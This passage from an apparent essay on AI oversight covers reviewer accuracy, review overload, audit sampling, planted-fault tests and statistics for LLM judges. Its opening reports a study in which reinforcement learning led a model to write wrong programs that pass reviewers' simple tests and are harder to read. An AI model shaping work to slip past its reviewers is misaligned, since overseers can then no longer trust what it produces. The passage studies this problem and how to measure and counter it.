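Reviewers face a harder problem when training has shaped the work to pass their checks. The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure this, although it used small models that are now long out of date. In its programming test, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They approved 30% of the wrong programs the model wrote before reinforcement learning and 48% of those it wrote afterwards. On the story questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. They approved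 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after training with a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But Wen and colleagues had found beforehand that people wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each program they checked, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which led the students to rely on tests even more.

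The doubts about the story experiment partly apply to this one too. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off about 30% of the programming problems before the model saw the end, and limited answers to a length that may have encouraged dense code. They didn't retrain the programming model, so their work can't show how much this mattered. Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They said they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long document either. That fairly describes many raters, but it makes the story experiment's claim narrower than the paper's title suggests.

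As a remedy, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating an answer's consequences and having the rater judge the answer after seeing them. This could help with advice whose faults only appear later, if the simulation is accurate.

Reviewers can also go wrong without any such training, because they respond to tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers, and they gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency in their overall preferences. Asking raters to mark specific errors instead of picking a favourite did not avoid the problem, because assertiveness distorted the error marking too.

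Tone is a poor shortcut for reviewers because a model can sound sure when it isn't. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the assertiveness of models' explanations with the models' internal certainty and found a correlation of 0.064, which is close to none. Readers in that study did notice how assertive an explanation was, but they could infer almost nothing from it about how certain the model was.

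### Deciding before the AI does

A common proposal is to make reviewers think before they can rely on an AI, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. A reviewer might have to record her own answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

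| | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but it didn't make people more accurate overall. The averages imply that people accepted about 72% of the AI's correct suggestions with a plain explanation and 67% with forcing, and this drop roughly offset the gain. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

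For oversight, it also matters how much a reviewer's agreement raises the odds that the AI was right. By the same estimates, agreement multiplied those odds by about 1.1 with a plain explanation and 1.4 with forcing. The reviewer's second opinion is therefore more useful with forcing, though still not very useful. The workers found the forced version more complex to use, and the three designs didn't differ significantly.

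Later tests have given mixed results. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, showed people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. People followed wrong suggestions less often than with no explanation, but the full explanation worked better still. The literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three cognitive forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The measures did especially little for people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

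*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) may explain this. It proposes that people check when the benefit seems worth the effort, and that forcing changes the effort involved. Five studies with 731 people fit that account, since explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. Making a reviewer wait ten seconds doesn't make the check easier, and she may not use the time to check.

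### Evidence helps more than verdicts

AI can make checking easier by finding the relevant material, but many tools also give a verdict. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied these two kinds of help separately in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with varying amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about 60% of the time on these, while unaided raters were right 69% of the time.

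Showing raters only the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised their accuracy to 73%. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and did not get worse when it was wrong. Showing them the verdict and reasoning as well helped more when the AI was right but made raters significantly worse when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Presenting two AI arguments for opposite conclusions didn't help either.

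Overall accuracy was highest when people judged only the sentences the AI was unsure about, which were 280 of 1,918, or about one in seven. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. Replacing its verdict on the doubtful ones with a majority vote of unaided people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and when the raters were given quotations it reached 91.3%.

Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters scored 83% on the full set, up from 75%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning and confidence now made them worse, so help that benefits new reviewers can hinder experienced ones.

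Help with finding evidence can also save reviewers time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court should rule against someone who never answered a lawsuit. They have to confirm, for example, that the file documents the debt agreement and the debt's chain of owners since then, much as GMAC's officer should have done. The assistant, which supplied citations, raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time for each requirement by about 13 seconds, or a quarter.

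Written critiques are a more demanding form of help because someone has to decide whether each criticism is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals. They judged 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct, so the AI reviewers found real problems that people had missed, but also some false ones. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI critique adds less new information than a second person's.

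A correct criticism also has to change somebody's mind. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a survey held when the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added AI reviews to its human ones. Of the people surveyed, 54% found the AI reviews useful, but only 14% said that an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The survey included authors, who were unlikely to change their view of their own work. Jain and colleagues report a related limit for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

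### When the work doubles

These experiments all gave reviewers a fixed number of items, but at work AI also increases the number of items to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

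The company roughly met its target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, so these reviewers hadn't become lazier. There were three times as many pull requests, and 21% of the new total is more than 39% of the old one. The number that each reviewer approved without comment doubled, and on the same figures, the number of pull requests with no human comment roughly quadrupled. The company's reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the extra code got little of it.

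A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and the company's results didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that counting reversals misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or the human reviews may never have prevented many reversals, so losing some of them would make little difference to this measure.

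### When effort becomes evidence

By Mayo's standard, a check is evidence only if it would probably have found the fault. An obvious objection is that this is easy to judge only in hindsight. Dissanayake and colleagues knew the fault was in refunds because they had put it there, whereas a participant who tested cancellations had made a sensible guess. Generic checks also have some use, since rerunning an example will expose code that crashes.

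A reviewer can still do better than guess by going through the requirements one by one and asking which of them the supplied tests would detect if the code got them wrong. One participant noticed that the example for merging labels never mixed capital and small letters, tried a mix, and found that the code failed. A reviewer can also check her own tests by deleting the line that subtracts refunds and running them again. Tests that still pass give no evidence that the code handles refunds correctly.

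Reviewers probably need a method like this, because their impressions of what a test covers are unreliable. Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers how completely each assertion captured a function's behaviour, and found a correlation of 0.18 between the answers and a measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect.

A reviewer with twice as many pull requests doesn't have time to work this way. If she has an hour for sixty changes, she can spend a minute on each, which is about enough to rerun the supplied example. She could instead spend ten minutes on each of six, roughly as long as participants took when they found and fixed a hidden fault, but then no human checks the other 54.

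## Audit samples: careful checks on a small share of cases

If the reviewer with sixty code changes picks her six at random, those six are also evidence about the 54 that nobody reads. Suppose all six are sound, and that she would have noticed any fault. If 23 or more of the sixty were faulty, a random six would all be sound less than 5% of the time, so she can be fairly confident that fewer than 23 are faulty. That assurance is weak, but it grows as she checks more changes. After fifty such hours she has examined 300 changes out of 3,000. If she still hasn't found a fault, she has good reason to think that fewer than 1% of the 3,000 have one.

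An audit sample is a random share of cases that someone checks carefully to draw a conclusion about all of them. Auditors of company accounts rely on samples because they can't look at every invoice. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard, defines audit sampling more broadly, as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items to evaluate some characteristic of the whole, which allows auditors to choose items by judgement. The British regulator, the FRC, calls sampling statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the result.

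An older standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, explains why auditors may accept some uncertainty. They weigh the cost and time of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the harm is too great, they must examine everything.

### "Nothing came to our attention"

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard that covers matters such as sustainability reports and compliance with the law, distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states her opinion positively, for instance that a report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, she accepts a higher risk and does less work. She may examine fewer items, or mostly question staff and look for odd trends in the totals. She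 then concludes only that nothing has come to her attention to make her believe the report is materially wrong.

The clerk who clears lease summaries unread could truthfully sign the second kind of statement, because someone who doesn't look for errors won't notice any. The standard has several rules to prevent this. The work must raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The auditor must summarise what she did and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. If she notices a sign of a material error, she must investigate until she can confirm it or rule it out. An AI developer who announces that its reviewers found no serious problems is offering something like limited assurance, usually without summarising the work.

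The IAASB considers both levels of assurance matters of professional judgement that auditors can't ordinarily quantify. It does name three components of the risk: an error may arise, the company's own controls may miss it, and the auditor's procedures may miss it too. The last, which the IAASB calls detection risk, equals one minus the auditor's catch rate. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, partly because auditors test selectively and partly because much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. With a random sample, an auditor can at least calculate the uncertainty that comes from testing selectively.

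### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose a share p of all cases is faulty and the auditor draws n of them at random. Each has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. She wants a clean sample to be unlikely, say 5% at most, if the fault rate is p or higher. She therefore needs (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so she needs 299 cases. If all 299 are clean, she can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. The 95% describes her method, which would give a clean sample at most one time in twenty if the rate were 1% or more. This meets Mayo's standard and quantifies it, because the test would probably have found a fault if faults had been that common.

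When the fault-rate limit p is low, the number of clean cases needed, n, is roughly 3/p, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. The total number of cases hardly matters once it is large, so a sample of 299 supports the same conclusion about 100,000 lease summaries as about ten million.

The formula assumes that the auditor catches every fault. If she catches only half, she finds a fault in a given case with probability p/2 instead of p, and needs 598 clean cases. The programmers in the coding-agent experiment, who fixed 39% of the hidden faults, would need 767. At ten minutes each, that is about 128 hours of checking, compared with 50 for an auditor who catches everything.

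Doubling the sample works only if she has the same chance of catching every fault. If she never spots a missing clause, 598 clean summaries are no evidence that missing clauses are rare.

A rule that allows no faults also fails many good systems. A system with a fault rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-case test only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. The auditor can allow one fault if she examines 473 cases, or two if she examines 628. But she has to choose the rule before she examines any cases. If she starts with 299, finds a fault and keeps adding cases until the total looks acceptable, she will certify bad systems more than 5% of the time.

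### Election audits that can end in a full count

Some US states check election results with risk-limiting audits. Officials can legitimately extend the sample during such an audit because the calculation includes the rules for extending it. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2008, and Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in November 2017. Officials begin by setting a risk limit, such as 5%, which is the largest chance they will accept that the audit leaves the wrong winner in place.

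In the most efficient version, the scanner keeps a record of how it read each paper ballot. Counties hand over those records before officials roll dice in public to start the random selection, so nobody who tampered with the records could have known which ballots would be checked. People then fetch the selected ballots and compare each one with the scanner's record.

Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of the ballots cast. One misread ballot can inflate that lead by at most two votes, when the scanner gives the winner a vote meant for the loser. So if the reported loser really won, the scanner must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. The audit must rule out an error rate of 1%, and at a 5% risk limit 299 matching ballots are enough, whether 100,000 people voted or three million. A lead of 0.2% would require about 3,000 matching ballots.

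If some ballots don't match, officials check more. One widely used version of the calculation starts with about 310 ballots in this example, to leave room for a few errors. Each ballot on which the scanner overstated the lead by one vote then adds about 70 ballots to the sample, and each overstatement of two votes adds about 340. If errors keep turning up, officials count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the election. Georgia went straight to a full hand count in the 2020 presidential election because the lead was only about a quarter of a percent. People counted some five million ballots, confirmed the winner, and found several thousand ballots that counties had left out of the first count.

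A sample of 299 can settle an election partly because the audit tests only whether the right candidate won, which it can confirm even if the scanner made a few hundred mistakes. It also helps that the paper ballots are evidence the scanner didn't produce, and that everyone knows in advance what will happen if the sample looks bad. In a similar audit of Cigna's bulk denials, an outside doctor would read the files for a random sample, with a prior commitment to reopen every denial if too many in the sample were wrong.

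### What a random sample leaves out

The most serious gap in audit sampling is rare catastrophes, which a random sample seldom includes. To rule out a rate of one dangerous action in 10,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 random cases and find no dangerous actions. For a rate of one in a million, they would have to check about three million. Financial auditors partly address this problem by dividing items into groups, often by monetary value, and examining all of the largest ones. A software company could likewise review every command that touches its production database and sample the rest, but this helps only if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

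A sample also describes only the conditions it came from. Last month's clean summaries are little evidence about a new version of the model, or about a kind of lease that the firm has just begun to handle. Continuous sampling shortens the delay in detecting a change but doesn't remove it. A firm that checks 30 summaries a day needs ten days to collect 299, and by then the developer may have changed the model again. A large increase in the fault rate would show up sooner. A day's sample would include at least one fault 96% of the time if the rate jumped to 10%, but only 26% of the time if it rose from 0.1% to 1%.

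Auditors also can't see some faults in the items they check. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) separates sampling risk, which comes from looking at only some of the items, from non-sampling risk, which covers every other reason for reaching a wrong conclusion. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk. If a voting machine prints the wrong name on a paper ballot and the voter doesn't notice, the paper and the scanner's record will match, and even a full hand count will repeat the error. Someone who checks lease summaries without seeing the leases has the same problem whether she checks 299 or 10,000.

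### Testing the reviewer with planted faults

Organisations can measure part of the non-sampling risk by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. The studies of radiologists and permission prompts did this once, as experiments, but airports do it routinely. X-ray scanner software occasionally projects the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the machine displays a message that the threat was a projection and shows the bag again without it, so that she can check for real threats. If she lets the bag through, the machine displays a message that she missed a projected threat.

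The share of projected threats a screener flags is her catch rate under normal working conditions, including queues and boredom. Interpreting it also requires her false alarm rate and enough trials. If she catches 45 of 50, her measured catch rate is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

An auditor can put such a figure into the sample-size formula. With a 90% catch rate, 332 clean cases support a fault rate below 1%. If she cautiously uses the bottom of the range, 78%, she needs 383. She can also estimate how many faults a reviewer has missed. If he caught 60% of the planted faults and found six real ones, there were probably about ten real faults in total, so he missed about four.

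Both calculations depend on planted faults being as hard to spot as real ones, but they may not be. A projected gun may blend badly into the image of the bag, and screeners may recognise pictures they have seen before. The projections also make threats far more common, which tends to make people look harder, so the measured rate may overstate how well screeners would do without them. Employers benefit from this closer attention as long as the planting continues.

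The score also covers only the screener's reading of the picture. A real weapon can still get through if a colleague then searches the bag carelessly, or if the passenger carries it under his clothes. In 2015, ABC News reported on tests of the whole checkpoint, in which undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. A firm that plants faults in its AI system's summaries should similarly check what happens after a reviewer objects, since someone may still send the summary to the client.

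### Adding a cheap judge to the human sample

Careful human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to supplement a few hundred of them with thousands of verdicts from an LLM judge. Treating those verdicts as correct gives a wrong estimate of a model's accuracy. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%.

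The error is predictable if the developer knows the judge's catch rate c and false alarm rate f. When a share α of the outputs are failures, the judge flags cα of the total correctly and f(1 − α) by mistake. Its expected flag rate is therefore

f + (c − f)α

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a test for certifying that a system's failure rate is below a limit α. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge labels the same outputs, which gives estimates of c and f. The judge then labels a much larger sample on its own. The system passes if the judge's flag rate there is below f + (c − f)α by a sufficient margin. For 95% confidence the margin is 1.645 times s, where

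s² = a(1 − a)/N + α²c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀

Here a is the expected flag rate at the limit, N is the number of outputs that only the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and sound outputs in the human sample. The first term comes from random variation in the judge's large sample. The other two come from uncertainty in the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate, which are estimated from the human sample.

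In one example, the failure limit is 5%, humans label 500 outputs and find 25 failures, and a judge labels another 10,000. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. At the limit, it would flag 450 of the 500 failures and 475 of the 9,500 sound outputs, or 9.25% in total. The margin is 1.7 points, so the system passes if the judge flags less than about 7.5%. A system with a true failure rate of 3.0% would pass about half the time.

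People could have run a simpler test on their 500 labels alone, certifying the system if they found no more than 16 failures. A system with a true failure rate of 3.4% would pass that test half the time. The 10,000 extra labels made the test worse, because a system now needs a failure rate below 3.4% to have the same chance of passing. In the table, a higher figure means a more sensitive test, and a perfect test would reach 5%.

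| Evidence | True failure rate at which a system passes half the time |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 3.4% |
| With 10,000 labels from a judge with 5% false alarms | 3.0% |
| The same judge, with unlimited labels | 3.1% |
| The same judge, with 10,000 labels and error rates known exactly | 4.4% |
| With 10,000 labels from a judge with 1% false alarms | 3.9% |

The calculation uses 25 failures, the number expected from a system right at the limit, but a sample with that many would not pass the human-only test. A system that fails 3% of the time would produce about 15, and using 15 instead changes the result very little.

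### Why the human sample sets the limit

Unlimited judge labels raise the figure only from 3.0% to 3.1%, because the developer can't tell which of the judge's flags are false alarms. The developer has to estimate the false alarm rate from the 475 sound outputs in the human sample, of which the judge flags about 24. That estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the false alarm rate is actually 6% instead of 5%, the judge will wrongly flag another 95 of the 9,500 sound outputs, and the developer will overestimate the failure rate by about 1.1 points. The human labels alone measure the failure rate with a standard error of just under one point, so estimating it through the judge is no more precise.

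False alarms matter more than misses here because sound outputs are so common. In the example, uncertainty about the false alarm rate accounts for 84% of s². Planting failures to measure the judge's catch rate perfectly would raise the figure only from 3.0% to 3.1%. The judge breaks even with the human-only test at a false alarm rate of about 3%, so a developer should find out whether a judge's rate is above or below that before relying on it. Feng and colleagues give a general formula for this comparison. They also warn developers to choose the judge on separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration sample makes false certificates more likely.

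We can roughly estimate the cost from Lambert's 2026 prices of $1 to $10 for a human preference label and less than a cent for an AI one. The 500 human labels would cost $500 to $5,000. The judge has to label those 500 outputs as well as the other 10,000, which adds at most $105. With 5% false alarms, the developer would pay that extra amount for a weaker test. With 1% false alarms, the combined test is as sensitive as one with about 1,140 human labels, so the judge replaces about 640 human labels, which would cost $640 to $6,400. Labels from lawyers or doctors would cost far more, so a judge with 1% false alarms would save more money, but one with 5% would still weaken the test.

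Human labels can also be wrong, and the test certifies only the failure rate those labels would show. If the people checking the sample notice only half of the failures, a certificate for "below 5%" supports a claim closer to "below 10%".

### Using both kinds of label at once

The test in *Noisy but Valid* uses the human labels only to measure the judge, not as direct evidence about the system. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses them for both purposes. It estimates an average by taking the judge's average on the large sample and adding the average difference (human minus judge) on the small one.

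Suppose people find 20 failures in 500 outputs (4.0%) and the judge flags 42 of the same outputs (8.4%), overstating the failure rate by 4.4 points. If the judge flags 9.0% of the large sample, the estimated failure rate is 9.0 − 4.4 = 4.6%. This is higher than 4.0% because the judge flagged a slightly smaller share of the outputs people checked than of the large sample.

The correction works without assuming anything about the judge's quality, but a poor judge adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can do worse than the human labels alone, and adds a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its labels are uninformative. In the earlier example, with the margin calculated the same way, the original method with the 5% judge reaches 3.3%, just below the 3.4% from human labels alone. The weighted version reaches 3.7% with the same judge, which it gives a little under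 half weight, and 4.1% with the 1% judge. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Llama models to judge toxic comments and unsafe answers. Prediction-powered methods usually beat their own test, though no method matched a test given the judge's exact error rates.

Feng and colleagues' approach still has some advantages. The judge's catch rate and false alarm rate show a developer how the judge goes wrong. Lee and Zeng's team also found that prediction-powered estimates can become biased when the human sample and the large sample come from different conditions, such as when failures have become more common. A correction that uses the two error rates stays accurate as long as those rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference also requires the judge to be independent of the labels used to correct it. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), if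 a developer has trained the judge on those labels, the judge's errors look smaller than they are and the confidence interval is too narrow.

### The most that a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many labels the judge supplies.

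Suppose, for example, that a system fails on 500 of 10,000 tasks and the judge makes 500 mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches all 500 failures and its mistakes are all false alarms. It then flags 1,000 outputs, and half of the flags are wrong. Only people can establish that proportion, but with the judge's help each human label is worth about 1.9 labels without the judge. If the judge's mistakes were all misses instead, it would flag nothing and be useless, although it would still agree with people 95% of the time.

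That is also why Dorner and colleagues distrust agreement rates, which developers often cite to justify replacing people. A judge's usefulness depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judge labels, each human label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. The judge with 5% false alarms agrees with people on 94.75% of outputs, while a system at the limit is right on 95%, so the bound just applies. Its ρ² is 0.41, and each human label is worth at most 1.7. The judge with 1% false alarms agrees with people on 98.55% of outputs, so the bound does not apply, and each human label can be worth up to 3.7.

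The proof assumes that people label a uniform random sample, that outputs either pass or fail, and that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. A judge can also do better on tasks where checking is much easier than producing the work, such as confirming that a report has the five sections a client asked for. The same limit applies to human judges, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the system, their labels are much less useful than an expert's.

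Dorner and colleagues tested the result on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and on conversations graded by experts. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the value of a human label stayed below two, often well below, except when the best judges of 2024 judged a much weaker model. Letting the judge express its uncertainty raised the value a little, but it stayed below two when the judged model was stronger or only slightly weaker than the judge. Those models are long out of date, but the bound is a theorem, and it applies whenever developers release a new model that is better than the ones available to judge it.

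Without human labels, a judge can also rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the exam, mark a series of invented models, each of which answered correctly every question the previous one did, plus some others. Because a judge marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself, GPT-4's verdicts badly distorted the ranking. More verdicts from the same judge don't help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's comparisons can't separate the quality of answers from the judge's bias toward elaborate ones, and that collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the difference. To separate the two, a developer needs some trusted labels, or pairs of answers that express the same content plainly and elaborately.

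### Deciding how many cases people should check, and which

Developers can use these results to plan how many human labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that anyone who treats a judge's labels as true will collect too few human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many are enough. If a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7, then 65 reviews and 2,000 judge ratings give the same precision. However many judge ratings are added, the study still needs at least 60 reviews, which is 200 × (1 − ρ²).

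That plan depends on knowing ρ² beforehand, usually from a small pilot study that may have given a favorable estimate by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get somewhat more accurate estimates from a small number of human labels by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge. This can bias the estimate slightly but makes it less variable. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

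The choice of which cases people review can matter more. Kim calculates that shifting human reviews toward the kinds of output on which the judge is less reliable reduces the number needed by up to 13%. Splitting the reviews between outputs the judge flagged and outputs it didn't could save many more when failures are rare. In the running example, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 46 flagged outputs, the ones whose status is most in doubt. If people instead reviewed about 200 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs, and the developer weighted the results by how common each group is, the standard error of the failure rate would fall from 0.97 points to about 0.53. Matching that with a random sample would take more than three times as many human labels. The gain is this large even with the judge that made the earlier test worse. Dorner and colleagues' bound doesn't rule it out, because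 people no longer label a uniform sample.

The flagged outputs also give reviewers more to find, since about half are real failures. The 300 unflagged outputs would probably contain only one or two, but reviewers need to check them to estimate how many failures the judge missed. Reviewers should get both groups mixed together, with the judge's verdicts hidden. Otherwise they may skim the outputs that the judge passed, and any failures that both they and the judge miss will go uncounted.
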